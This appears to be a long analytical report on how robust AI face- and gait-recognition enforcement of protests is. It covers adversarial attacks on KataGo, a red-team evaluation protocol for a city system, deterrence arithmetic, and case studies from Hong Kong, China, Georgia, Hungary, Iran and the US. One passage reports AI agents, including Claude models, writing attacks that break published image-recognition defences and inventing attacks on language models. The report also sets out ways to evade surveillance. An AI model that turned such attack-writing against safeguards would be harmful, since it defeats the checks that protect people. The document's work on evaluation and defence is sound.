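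The first attack on KataGo tricked it into ending the game too early. The attack won 99.9% of games against a version that didn't look ahead, and used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule that prevented the trick. When they repeated the attack, it found a completely different method, in which KataGo's stones form a ring and KataGo doesn't detect that the whole ring is about to be captured. The ring attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and used less than 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The attacking program loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the ring trick and used it to beat several top programs.

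*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. Each worked well against the original attack but failed against a new one.

| Repair | Games lost to the original attack | Games lost to a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions | None | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent | 81% |
| A different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

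The attack in the first row needed only 8% of the compute that went into the defence, and the attack in the second row needed less than 5%. Nearly all the new attacks were variations on the ring. A human who has seen the ring once can defend against all of these variations, but the programs learned each one separately.

The nine rounds gave the program some protection. The 81% comes from a new attacker that had never faced the intermediate versions, and it won only 4% of games when the program examined eight times as many positions per move. However, the attacker that had developed through all nine rounds still won 42% when the program examined far more positions than that.

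In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker did relatively poorly, so the program seemed to have become robust. The ninth attacker beat all three of those versions, and Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck. An evaluator who stopped at the first failed attack would have approved the program at round five.

These attackers could learn faster than a crowd can, because they could play against a copy of KataGo any number of times, while protesters get one set of results per gathering. But the attackers could only make legal moves, whereas protesters can bring umbrellas, cover the lens or all dress alike. The team chose Go because it expected the game to favour the defender.

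### A protocol for the city

The city's evaluator could run each round as follows:

1. The volunteers try the methods from the earlier tests, and the evaluator records who was fined, who was missed and who was fined by mistake.
2. An independent team studies the failures and designs new methods until it beats one of the requirements or uses up its budget. The evaluator pays this team, so the vendor has no hold over it.
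3. The vendor receives the recordings and repairs the system.
4. The evaluator repeats every earlier method and the benign test, because a repair can undo a previous one or increase false matches.
5. A fresh team joins the old one, and the next round begins.

The results might look like this. The figures are invented, and the city needs to fine at least 30% of those present.

| Round | Team's effort before it found a successful method | Share fined with that method | Share fined after the repair |
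|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days | 5% | 34% |
| 2 | 6 days | 12% | 33% |
| 3 | 25 days | 21% | 31% |
| 4 | None found in 60 days | 32% (best attempt) | No repair needed |

A vendor that ran only the first round could truthfully report 34%, and a critic could just as truthfully report 5%. The effort in the second column is more useful than either figure. If it rises steeply from round to round, the repairs are blocking whole families of methods, but if it stays at two days, each repair is blocking only one method, such as a particular scarf.

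The team's access to the system greatly affects the result. The city's protesters have the lowest of the three levels of access that Nasr and colleagues distinguish, because they see only the system's final decisions, as fines. One of the twelve defences depended on attackers not knowing how it worked. The search program beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it, so secrecy gave some protection, but a single leak would end it.

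The evaluator should hire two teams, one with the access described in the specification and one with a full copy of the software. The first team's results give the better estimate of what will happen this year. The difference between the two teams' results shows how much the city would lose if an employee, or another city that had bought the same product, leaked a copy.

The evaluator shouldn't pass the system until at least two fresh teams in a row have used their full budgets and failed to defeat it. Six rounds would be a sensible minimum here, because the specification covers six gatherings. The evaluator can stop earlier and fail the system if the vendor can no longer meet the requirements after a repair, or if each new method takes as little effort as the last.

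### Predicting how people will respond to a rule

An authority could also predict how people will respond to a rule before announcing it, rather than only repairing the rule after they resist. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game in which the authority first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then changes their own features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. In the paper's example, a school favours children whose parents own many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who hear about this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

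Suppose the city fines everyone who stays in the square beyond a time limit, and its cameras recognise everybody. Protesters plan to stay for at least 60 minutes and everyone else plans a shorter visit. The fine is €50, and each minute that people give up costs them €1. If the city sets the limit at 60 minutes, somebody who planned to stay $t$ minutes leaves just in time whenever

$$t - 60 < 50$$

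so only those who planned to stay at least 110 minutes pay. If the city sets the limit at 10 minutes instead, people leave in time when $t - 10 < 50$. Everyone who planned to stay an hour or more now stays and pays, and nobody else does. The city fines exactly the people it wanted to fine by setting the limit 50 minutes too low on purpose.

This burdens bystanders, because a café customer who planned to stay for 45 minutes now leaves after 10. It also depends on the city's estimate of how much it costs protesters to change their appearance. If they can restart the clock for €5 by coming back in a different jacket, everyone who planned to overstay will change jackets, and no time limit will work.

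*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) measured how much it can help to anticipate people's responses. In an experiment based on one in the earlier paper, a rule was 81% accurate when nobody responded to it and about 54% accurate when people did, barely better than a coin toss. A rule that correctly anticipated the responses was about 80% accurate.

An authority might prefer to keep its rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from its decisions. The theory suggests that the authority should rely on features that are hard to change. For example, the way a person walks might be harder to change than a face is to cover.

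### Recognising people by gait and body shape

IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, has funded the best-known work on this. Its *BRIAR* (2025) describes a 48-month programme to recognise people from watchtowers and drones by face, gait and body shape. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) tested a system built for the programme on 424 people filmed from long distances or steep angles. The table shows how often the system confirmed a person's identity when set to accept one impostor in 1,000.

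| What the system used | Face hidden or too small | Face visible |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 30.7% | 66.4% |
| Gait | 61.2% | 66.3% |
| Body shape | 47.8% | 55.4% |
| All three | 65.0% | 83.1% |

Without a clear view of the face, face recognition succeeded half as often, but the combined system's success rate fell by only 18 percentage points. A scarf would therefore protect its wearer much less against the combined system than against an ordinary camera.

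The city has a harder task, because it must find a name for someone who may not be on file. Liu and colleagues tested this with a threshold at which 1% of searches for people not on file returned a name. The system missed 44.9% of the people on file when their faces were visible and 69.3% when they weren't. In a NIST test of face recognition in video, it missed 32%, while three competing systems missed 53% to 66%.

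The main searches covered only about 880 people at a time. To keep the 1% rate with a million residents on file, the city would need a threshold roughly a thousand times stricter, which would make it miss many more people.

It would also need recordings of how a million residents walk. States hold passport photographs but seldom videos of identified people walking. The city could collect these on ordinary days by filming residents whose faces its cameras recognise, and then use them to identify the same people when they come to a protest in masks.

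Even then, gait recognition may not work well in a new place. In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 people at up to 100 metres, in two sessions several weeks apart. They tested four published gait programs on the footage without retraining them on it. Even when people walked normally, the best program at each camera position ranked the right person first less than 30% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a random guess. The IARPA programme's system was trained on the programme's own recordings, which probably explains part of the difference.

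A better lens may help the city more than gait recognition, at least when faces are uncovered. When people stopped and faced a third-floor camera 100 metres away that had a zoom lens, four face recognition programs missed 0.4% to 2.5% of them. Without the zoom, faces were about 18 pixels wide and the programs did little better than chance.

Gait recognition programs are improving quickly on standard tests. One in *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) correctly identified 91% of people in normal conditions, 64% after they changed clothes and 28% at night. On the same test, *MHRGait* (2026) reports gains over the method it builds on of 18 points with changed clothes and 28 points at night.

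But the people in these recordings weren't trying to fool anyone. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) notes that neither the IARPA programme nor the system built for it measures resistance to deception. There is research on hiding one's gait, but *GaitProtector* (2026), for example, edits silhouettes on a computer, which a protester can't do in the street. The city's team should first test crude methods, such as loose ponchos, heavy bags and a deliberate limp. If 5,000 people wear the same poncho, the system may get very little information from body shape. Nobody seems to have published that test, so gait's advantage to the authority is plausible but unproven.

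### What a round costs and how long it takes

During the nine rounds of Go, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as retraining the program to resist them. Yet the ninth attacker had used only 26% as much computing in total as its victim, because the victim's total included KataGo's original training. The developer also has to anticipate every method that could work, since the attacker needs only one.

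The cost of copies matters more to the city than the cost of designs. At the earlier prices of €50,000 for a design and €20 for each copy, 5,000 protesters would pay €150,000 in total. If 50 cities use the software, a repair that costs the vendor €100,000 comes to €2,000 per city. Protesters in those cities could share the design too, but each would still need a new copy after every repair. Buying a new copy for each of six gatherings could cost each person €120, which some people would not pay.

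Speed may matter more than money. Let $a$ be the number of days resisters need to find and spread a new method after a repair, and $r$ the number of days the vendor needs to notice and fix it. In the long run, resisters have a working method for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{r}{a + r}$$

If the resisters take 30 days and the vendor takes 10, the share is 25%. It would still be 25% if AI made both sides ten times faster.

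AI can't shorten every step equally, though. Suppose the resisters spend 25 of their 30 days waiting for a gathering and for the fines, and the vendor takes 5 of its 10 days to notice the problem, since people the system misses leave no log entry. If AI reduced all the other work to nothing, the share would fall to 5/(25 + 5), or about 17%. If the resisters had a copy of the software, they could test methods at home without waiting, and the share would approach 100%. AI therefore seems likely to favour the authority while its software stays secret, and the resisters once they have a copy.

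AI can already do some of this work. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which is no longer true. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the papers and code of published defences for image recognition and asked them to write attacks. The best agent broke 21% of the real-world defences. In a later version, several agents together broke 37%. One of them, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% alone, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Claudini* reports that AI agents have since invented attacks on language models that outperform the existing ones. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* and would presumably do better.

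Those agents had the defences' code, as a vendor does with its own product. A vendor could run such agents against its software before every release, which would speed up the step that held back the repairs in Go. The agents would help less against a crude method like covering a lens, which retraining can't fix. The authority can also respond with laws, such as a ban on masks.

Which side moves last depends on the task. An authority that fines people from stored footage moves last because it can search the footage again after each repair to its system. If a crowd only has to hold a square for an hour, the crowd moves last, because a repair made the next week comes too late.

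### What 300 trials without a miss can prove

Suppose the team makes 300 attempts to get past the final version and the system catches all of them. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$$

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, if no trial produces a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

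This limit applies only to the opponent who took part. After its extra training on ring positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, so it could have passed a test of 300 games against it. A modified attacker then won 92% of games. Nasr and colleagues point out that passing a test doesn't prove a defence is robust, only that the test failed to show it was broken.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If 30 volunteers each walk past ten times in the same kind of snood, the evaluator learns very little beyond how well that snood works.

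The city mostly needs to know whether somebody will find a new method, so it should count teams as well as attempts. If ten independent teams all fail, the chance that another team like them would succeed could still be as high as 26% ($1 - 0.05^{1/10}$), at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, about 300 teams would have to try and fail, which is more than any city is likely to hire.

A useful statement of the result would be that two teams of five people, with €50,000 each and no copy of the software, made 300 attempts over 60 days and never got past the system. That result should lapse if the vendor changes the software in a way that could affect recognition, or if a copy leaks.

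## The record of automated enforcement against real protest movements

The rounds described so far were planned tests. Governments and protest movements have gone through similar rounds on the street since at least 2019, but there protesters risk prison and no neutral party records the results. Governments usually responded to disguises with new laws or another source of data rather than better face recognition. Georgia has relied more than most on identifying protesters afterwards and fining them. Its daily protests have shrunk but continued for more than two years.

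### Hong Kong's masks and lamp posts

Protests against a bill to allow extradition to mainland China began in Hong Kong in June 2019. Many demonstrators assumed that cameras could identify them, so they wore masks and goggles, held umbrellas in front of street cameras, painted over lenses and pointed lasers at the cameras. In August police arrested a student leader who had bought ten laser pointers, which the police called offensive weapons. A crowd then gathered outside the city's space museum to shine lasers at its dome.

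On 24 August protesters brought down a "smart" lamp post with an electric saw and ropes. The city had installed about 50 of these posts to collect data on traffic and weather, and people suspected that their cameras recognised faces. Officials denied it, and nobody has proved them wrong. Bloomberg later reported that the police had had access to face recognition software for at least three years, but it is unclear whether they used it on protesters. The city lost equipment that may never have threatened the crowd, because people didn't believe officials' account of it.

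On 4 October the government used emergency powers from 1922 to ban face coverings at protests, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. Thousands of people marched in masks that night. A court struck down the ban in November, but the city's highest court upheld the ban in December 2020, by which time pandemic rules required masks in public. Police arrested more than 10,000 people over the whole movement, which faded with the pandemic and the national security law of June 2020. The case shows that a large crowd will wear masks and keep wearing them after a ban, but it provides almost no evidence about how well face recognition works on masked faces.

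Under a mask ban, police can arrest a masked protester without first finding out who they are. But that puts officers back in the street, which automated enforcement was supposed to avoid. Bans can also enrage people. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Georgian parliament bans masks, fireworks during protests*, Ukraine's government restricted masks and helmets at protests in 2014 as part of a package of laws that set off worse clashes and that parliament soon repealed.

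### China's phone records

In late November 2022, after a fire in Urumqi killed at least ten people, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere protested against pandemic lockdowns. *How China's Police Used Phones and Faces to Track Protesters* (New York Times, 2022) describes a man in his twenties named Zhang who went to a protest in Beijing in a balaclava and goggles. When he thought plainclothes officers were following him, he ducked into some bushes, changed his jacket and lost them. The police called him the next day and said his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later, three officers knocked at his door, although he hadn't told them where he lived.

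A phone that is switched on keeps registering with nearby masts, so the network has a rough record of where it has been. China requires people to prove their identity when they get a number, so the record is linked to a name even if the phone's owner covers their face.

A record of which phones were near a protest is, on its own, a crude way to identify protesters. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 protesters and 9,000 other people are within range of the same masts one evening. Only one phone in ten belongs to a protester. If half of the protesters go to a second gathering across town, and one in 100 of the others happens to be there too, the phones recorded both times belong to 500 protesters and 90 bystanders, so about 85% of them belong to protesters. This shows why people who protest repeatedly are much easier to find than people who go once.

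Protesters can defeat this method by leaving their phones at home, but then they cannot film, call a lawyer or find out where the crowd is going. Police also stopped people in the street and searched their phones for foreign apps. The large protests ended within days, and the government dropped most of its pandemic rules on 7 December, but police kept quietly detaining participants for weeks. Nobody outside the government knows how many people police traced, or how many masked protesters they never found. An evaluator who tested only the cameras would still have underrated this authority, since Zhang's disguise may have worked perfectly against them.

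### Georgia's delayed fines

On 28 November 2024 Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, suspended talks on joining the European Union, a month after winning an election that its opponents called rigged. Crowds filled Rustaveli Avenue, outside parliament in Tbilisi, and the government first tried to disperse them by force. The *Briefing Note on Freedom of Assembly in Georgia* (2026), by GYLA, an association of Georgian lawyers who defend protesters, lists seven mass dispersals in ten days. Amnesty International's *Anatomy of Repression* (2026) reports that 300 of the 460 people arrested during the December protests said police had physically abused them. The protests continued and spread to 37 of the country's 55 cities.

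In December, the national emergency centre bought 30 cameras that can recognise faces. The purchase became public after Georgian Dream had proposed a ban on face coverings at protests, according to Social Justice Center, a Georgian rights group. Parliament passed the ban that month and raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari, which Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2025) puts at about twice the average monthly income. The interior ministry and the city of Tbilisi also bought surveillance cameras and licences worth about $1.2 million, according to Democracy Research Institute's *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026). About 670 paid fines at the new rate would cover that amount.

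AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced*, the most detailed investigation of the system, follows a lecturer it calls Nino. In mid-March 2025 a court official phoned to summon her to a hearing about a road she had allegedly blocked two and a half months earlier. At the hearing she saw footage of herself, and the court fined her 5,000 lari but never sent her the ticket. Five months later her bank accounts were frozen, and she raised the money from friends and strangers in half an hour. She has since largely given up the daily protests because she didn't want to keep asking people for money.

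Police officers at these protests could have fined people on the spot, but Social Justice Center says they rarely did. Instead, they worked from recordings. To match faces with names, the ministry has a program called Polyface, which can search the photographs in Georgia's civil registry. It has bought Polyface from the Moscow company Papillon since 2013. Russia had already punished people this way after the 2021 protests supporting the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, using one program that searched passport photographs and another that searched social media.

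The ministry publishes too little to show how many people Georgia fined. Civil.ge, citing GYLA, puts the total at 2 million lari by 18 March 2025, which is 400 fines at the new rate, or more if some dated from before the increase. The News International's *Georgia cracks down on pro-EU protests with crippling fines* quotes an opposition party's figure of more than $6.5 million for January alone, or about 3,600 fines. Social Justice Center also reports thousands of people fined, so GYLA's total probably leaves many out.

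### How Georgians resisted, and what the state did next

In August 2025, Cornet saw protesters on Rustaveli Avenue covering their faces with costume masks, broad-brimmed hats, lace, medical masks and sunglasses (*In Tbilisi*, 2025). Other protesters told AlgorithmWatch that they had stopped chanting, left their whistles and posters at home, wore neutral clothes or took long detours around the cameras. The masks also meant that people could no longer find their friends in the crowd.

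Protesters also resisted the collection of fines. Charities raised donations and paid people's fines, and for a while people were almost proud to be fined. Amnesty International reported that a court froze the accounts of five of these funds in March 2025. Seven more organisations lost access to their accounts in August, and some believe this was because they had helped people with fines, according to *Report on Developments in Georgia in Respect of Human Rights* (Grzebyk, 2026), an inquiry for 23 member states of the OSCE, a European security organisation. Some people took out loans. One winemaker with three fines moved his income through somebody else's account, which protected it but left him unable to save.

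The funds matter for judging the technology because freezing them did not require better cameras. A correct identification cost a protester little while donors paid, but could cost two months' income once the donors were gone.

The deterrent effect of fines is also limited. Human Rights Watch describes a teacher, Gota Chanturia, whom courts fined 365,000 lari, nearly 14 years of average income, for 73 alleged roadblocks. A 74th fine would hardly have changed his situation. In Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Tbilisi Protesters Persist Amid Arrests and Fines*, a computer engineer with 85,000 lari in penalties and frozen accounts said he refused to pay, and he kept attending protests. People like these are the resisters in the earlier threat model who accept punishment, and identifying them again achieves nothing.

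In October 2025 the government replaced fines for wearing a mask or blocking a road with up to 15 days in jail, and repeat offenders faced prison. The engineer served eight days. Official figures that GYLA cites show that police held 140 people for assembly offences in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 20 in the first three quarters. One teacher described moving from the road to the pavement when the law on roads changed, then further back in December when parliament restricted gatherings on pavements too.

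Police could identify protesters quickly by then. The interior ministry said that on 19 October police identified 27 people who had blocked the avenue the day before, and Amnesty International reports that they detained 14 of them. But each arrest needed officers, a judge and a cell. If the automated fines had been enough, the government would have had little reason to return to labour-intensive methods. It may just have wanted harsher punishment, though, and jail may have worked better because people knew the cameras could identify them.

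### What the Georgian system demonstrably did

Much of what people believe about this system comes from its sellers or from inference.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Courts punish people on the basis of street camera footage | Court hearings and case files; sometimes the footage is the only evidence |
| The ministry has software that can match faces with registry photographs | Procurement contracts |
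| Some cameras move from face to face without an operator | Camera footage that fits a documented feature of Polyface |
| The software, and not an officer, made the match in a given case | Mostly inferred |
| The software identifies people in masks | Makers' claims; no published case |

The fourth row is uncertain because of how the courts work. Lawyers told Human Rights Watch that nobody in court questions officers who say they identified a protester from footage. After the first dozen times, an officer might have recognised Chanturia without any software. Biometric Update noted that in early 2025 officials still said only the airport and border posts had face recognition cameras. One lawyer did hear a prosecutor mention artificial intelligence in court, before a colleague grabbed the prosecutor's arm and told her to be quiet.

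AlgorithmWatch states that Polyface can identify covered faces, and Social Justice Center found a similar claim on the website of the Chinese cameras' manufacturer. Neither describes a case in which the system identified someone through a mask. The claim could be true, since the best software does well with surgical masks on cooperative travellers. Grzebyk heard from people who were fined or detained for covering their faces, but an officer may have stopped them in person, or a camera may have captured their faces earlier in the evening when their masks were down.

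That last possibility deserves more attention than it gets. According to AlgorithmWatch, the camera rests on each face for a few seconds and captures anyone who looks up or turns round. Suppose it passes a protester every ten minutes and has a 10% chance each time of catching her uncovered and in focus. Over three hours it makes 18 passes, so the chance of at least one good picture is

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

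The rates are invented. But a system that searches a whole evening's footage doesn't have to recognise a masked face if the wearer lowers the mask to drink, smoke or talk on the phone.

### Whether the fines broke the movement

AlgorithmWatch concludes that force alone could not break the protest movement, and that the authorities broke it by using surveillance to make people afraid. The order of events supports this. Crowds returned after the beatings of late 2024 but thinned out after the fines arrived and the funds closed. Several people told its reporters that fear of the cameras was a main reason they stopped going, including a student who had been attending five times a week.

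The protests continued, so "broke" is too strong a word. After 580 days, hundreds of people, and perhaps thousands, still gathered every evening. Кавказский Узел's *Активисты у парламента раскритиковали качество ремонта проспекта Руставели* (2026) reported from Rustaveli Avenue on day 736, in early December. Tens of thousands of people rallied in Tbilisi on 28 November 2026, the second anniversary. The Brussels Times' *Tens of thousands of pro-Europeans protest in Georgian capital* (2026) attributes that estimate to the police, who rarely exaggerate the size of opposition crowds. Euronews' *Tens of thousands rally in Georgia to demand return to EU path* (2026) gives the same figure, though De Bartolo (2026), in *Tbilisi, a due anni dalle prime proteste*, writes only of thousands. The system, together with everything that came with it, seems to have deterred most people from attending daily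 without ending their willingness to turn out for big occasions.

Crowd size may explain part of the difference. If the ministry can process 50 people a night, each person's risk is 10% in a crowd of 500 and 0.1% in a crowd of 50,000. The ministry also told reporters that it fined people only when the crowd was too small to justify blocking the road, so people in a big crowd were safer legally as well. Once attendance starts to fall, the risk to everyone who remains goes up, and more of them leave. On an anniversary, everybody expects a big crowd and therefore a lower risk, so more people come.

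In Georgia, waiting for a fine was part of the penalty, even though slow punishment usually deters less, as an earlier section assumed. A protester could collect several fines before the first one reached her, and people who had already stopped attending still feared that the ministry would find them in old footage. The effect depended on the ministry keeping everything and on people knowing that it did.

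The government evidently thinks the cameras are worth having. Kokaia (2026) reports in *Mdinaradze* that the minister who coordinates the police wants to extend face recognition from central Tbilisi to the whole country. By April 2026 the interior ministry ran 9,822 cameras, about a quarter of them number-plate readers. The country's data protection authority had ceased to exist a month earlier, and the state auditor had taken over its duties.

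### Budapest and the size of the crowd

Hungary made similar threats in 2025 but didn't carry them out. In the spring its parliament changed the law so that police could ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify participants, who risked fines of up to €500. Organisers risked up to a year in prison. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, responded by declaring the march a municipal event, which he said put it outside the ban. The police banned it anyway, and the justice minister repeated the threats.

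The march took place on 28 June. Estimates of the crowd range from about 100,000 to the organisers' figure of more than 200,000; the previous record was 35,000. Nine days later the police announced that they would not take action against anyone who had attended. Silk (2025), in *Budapest police say won't prosecute Pride participants*, adds that the mayor was under investigation.

Telex's *Police will not initiate proceedings against Budapest Pride participants* (2025) summarises a statement in which the police said that the organisers' contradictory messages and the city's role might have led people to believe the march was legal. This reason was convenient but plausible, since a court might well have accepted it as a defence. The size of the crowd may therefore not have been what prevented enforcement.

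A crowd of this size could probably not overload the recognition and billing, but it could overload the courts if enough people appealed. If checking each match took an official 15 minutes, 100,000 cases would need 25,000 hours of work, which 14 people could do in a year. A national police force could spare that many. Contested hearings would take far longer. Georgian courts heard 37 protest cases on one busy day in October 2025, and at that pace 100,000 hearings would take more than seven years. The mayor's legal manoeuvre added to the effect of the crowd's size, because it gave each fined participant a decent argument to make. The government also faced an election the following year, and fining 100,000 people would have been unpopular.

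As far as anyone can tell, the march didn't test the face recognition software. Silk writes that the authorities used it to identify participants in advance, but gives no source, and the police have published no account of any search. We therefore can't say whether the crowd would have defeated the software. The threat of punishment did fail, because most people came with their faces uncovered and the punishment never followed.

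### Iran, where many women stopped hiding

Iran requires women to cover their hair in public, so a woman can visibly break the law without attending a gathering. Mahsa Amini's death in the custody of the morality police in September 2022 set off nationwide protests. The police then withdrew many of their patrols, and in April 2023 they announced that they would use cameras to identify unveiled women. For women in cars, the police needed only the number plate. The car's owner received a text message and could lose the use of the car after a repeat offence. Vetted volunteers could also report cars through an app called Nazer.

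The police published figures in June 2023, after about two months.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Warning texts | Almost 1,000,000 |
| Orders to take a car off the road | 133,174 |
| Cars confiscated | 2,000 |

Officials confiscated about one car for every 500 warnings. Software and volunteers could easily increase the number of warnings, but each confiscation still required someone to tow the car.

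Since 2016 people had used an app called Gershad to mark morality patrols on a map so that others could avoid them, but this does not work against a camera at every junction. Open refusal was more important. Women went out unveiled in growing numbers, and by 2025 they were a common sight in Tehran. United Nations investigators reported that year that the state had added drones and, at one Tehran university, face recognition at the gate. But in December 2024 the state had shelved a law that would have increased the penalties. Most of these women did not try to avoid being identified, and many must have known that a camera would record them. The system failed to deter them because so few warnings led to anything worse.

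### Mobile Fortify and American immigration raids

American immigration officers use face recognition on one person at a time, at close range. 404 Media revealed in June 2025 that they had an app called Mobile Fortify. The officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs, including those taken of travellers at the border. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 that officers had used it more than 100,000 times.

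A scarf does little to stop an officer from scanning someone's face, because the officer can pull it down. The documented evasion happens earlier, when people warn each other about officers nearby. Neighbours blow whistles when they see a raid, and the app ICEBlock let users report where agents were. Apple removed it from its store in October 2025 under pressure from the Justice Department. Neither the warnings nor the app's removal had anything to do with how well the software recognises a face.

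The app makes mistakes even at this range. 404 Media reported an officer's testimony that it returned two different wrong names for one handcuffed woman.

Many of the agents also wear masks, so activists have tried to identify them. One activist told Politico in August 2025 that his group had named at least 20 masked officers, partly by using AI to reconstruct the hidden part of the face and then searching for the resulting image online. His account is better evidence than a vendor's marketing that a mask can fail to hide someone's identity in the field, but he was describing his own work, and nobody has published how many attempts produced a wrong name or no name.

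### What face recognition did to unrest across China

A single case can't isolate the effect of the cameras. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tried to do this statistically for China by matching records of nearly 3 million government purchases with more than 9,000 reports of local unrest from a database of events in news stories.

Unrest in an area led local police to buy more face recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the following quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the purchases work, because the places with the most cameras will tend to be the places with the most trouble. A simple comparison could make face recognition look useless, or even harmful.

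The economists got around this with the weather. People are more likely to protest on a fine day than in a downpour, and police don't control the weather. In simplified form, their second test was

$$U = a\,W + b\,(W \times A)$$

where $U$ is unrest in an area, $W$ measures how far the weather favours protest, and $A$ is the amount of face recognition that the police had bought before. If $a$ is positive and $b$ is negative, good weather brings people out, but less so where the police have more of the technology. That was the result. The companies that won the contracts also went on to write about 49% more software in the two years afterwards, so unrest may indirectly have paid for better tools.

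This is the best evidence that face recognition reduces protest in practice, but it has several weaknesses. Unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random. An area that bought face recognition may also have hired informers or trained riot police in the same year, and $b$ would include their effect. The unrest figures rely on news reports, so areas that became better at censorship would appear to become calmer. The data also end before November 2022, when people protested in some of the most heavily watched cities in the world. The study measures how often mostly local unrest occurs, so its findings are compatible with a rare national outburst that the cameras don't prevent.

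It also doesn't show why protest fell. People may have stayed at home because they feared the cameras, or police may have found and jailed the organisers. Only the second explanation requires the software to work. A camera that recognises nobody could still deter people who believe it works, until they learn that it doesn't.

### What these cases leave uncounted

People who evade a system successfully don't appear in court files, and they have good reason to keep quiet. Suppose 5,000 people attend a protest, 2,000 of them in masks, and the authority fines 20 of the masked protesters and 300 of the others. Lawyers would meet 20 clients who were caught despite wearing masks, and word would spread that masks don't work. Yet the system would have caught only 1% of the masked protesters, compared with 10% of the others. Calculating those rates requires knowing how many protesters wore masks, and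 none of the published accounts from Hong Kong, China or Georgia includes that count.

The opposite error is also possible, because an authority may identify far more people than it punishes and keep their names. Zhang learned that the police had his phone's location when they called him. Someone the police had located but chose not to call would probably think it had been easy to leave no trace.

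In every case, the government also used other measures alongside surveillance. After weeks of beatings, Georgia raised fines tenfold, froze the funds that paid them, and then jailed protesters. China stationed police on every corner. Because these measures were combined, neither a drop in attendance nor continued protest shows how much effect the cameras had.

Georgia offers a chance to better separate the effect of cameras from that of penalties. Protests took place in dozens of cities, and the new penalties applied everywhere, but the new cameras were mainly in the centre of Tbilisi. If attendance fell much faster on Tbilisi's Rustaveli Avenue than in towns with few cameras, that would suggest the cameras reduced attendance in addition to any effect of the penalties. Researchers could estimate crowd sizes from old photographs. They could also anonymously survey a random sample of former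 protesters about what they wore and whether they were ever fined.

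## Setting the required robustness and comparing it with human enforcers

How robust an AI enforcer has to be depends mostly on what the authority wants it to do. If the fine is large enough, a system that identifies one masked protester in twenty can keep most people at home. But a system that has to keep a crowd out of a square can fail even if it stops 95% of the people who try to enter. Human officers set a surprisingly low standard, because people are also bad at recognising disguised strangers. However, an officer can pull down a scarf, and the same trick seldom fools a whole police force at once.

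### How likely a fine has to be

Suppose going to a gathering is worth an amount $V$ to a protester, meaning the most she would pay to be there. If she goes, she has a chance $p$ of paying a fine $F$. She stays at home when

$$p \times F > V$$

so any chance above $V/F$ deters her. If going is worth €50 and the fine is €1,620, roughly the size of Georgia's 5,000-lari fine, that chance is

$$\frac{50}{1{,}620} \approx 3.1\%$$

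A system that identifies 5% of masked people is therefore good enough, even though a test report would show it missing 95% of its targets. The system costs her €81 on average, more than the gathering is worth to her.

The city's placeholder requirement, to fine at least 30% of the people present, suits a fine of about €167. If the fine is €1,620, the requirement is almost ten times stricter than necessary.

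The condition also changes how some of the earlier experiments look. The software recognised eight of the 20 people wearing the computer-designed make-up in at least one frame, even though the make-up had seemed a clear success. If the city could fine people on the basis of one frame, each wearer would face a 40% chance of a fine, about 13 times the chance needed to deter her. The true chance would be lower, because a real city would have far more than 20 people on file and would need a stricter match threshold, but it could fall a long way and still deter her.

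Two changes that have nothing to do with recognition can rescue the protester.

| Situation | What a fined person pays | Chance needed to deter her | Chance she faces | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system identifies 5% of a small crowd | €1,620 | 3.1% | 5% | Stays at home |
| Supporters pay 90% of each fine | €162 | 31% | 5% | Goes |
| The authority can process 2,000 cases among 200,000 marchers | €1,620 | 3.1% | 1% | Goes |

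The money in the second row has to come from outside the crowd. If 5,000 people attend and the city fines 250 of them, supporters must find about €365,000 per gathering, or €73 per person attending. If the protesters raised that among themselves, each would still pay €81 on average, including their own share of the fines. Pooling would protect them from a ruinous bill but wouldn't make the gathering cheaper. Georgia's solidarity funds also took donations from people who weren't protesting, which may be why the courts froze the funds.

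In the third row, better cameras would not help, because the case-processing office is the bottleneck. To deter 200,000 people, the authority would need to process about 6,200 cases instead of 2,000. That might be easier than improving the recognition of masked faces, especially if software drafts the paperwork.

### People differ, and they act on what they believe

The 3.1% figure applies to a single protester. Suppose the value of going still averages €50 across the crowd, but most people value it less than that and a few value it much more (an exponential distribution). An average cost of €81 would then leave about 20% of them attending, since $e^{-81/50} \approx 0.2$. To keep 95% at home, the authority would have to raise the chance of a fine to about 9%. Those who kept coming would be the most committed protesters, whom the authority probably most wants to deter.

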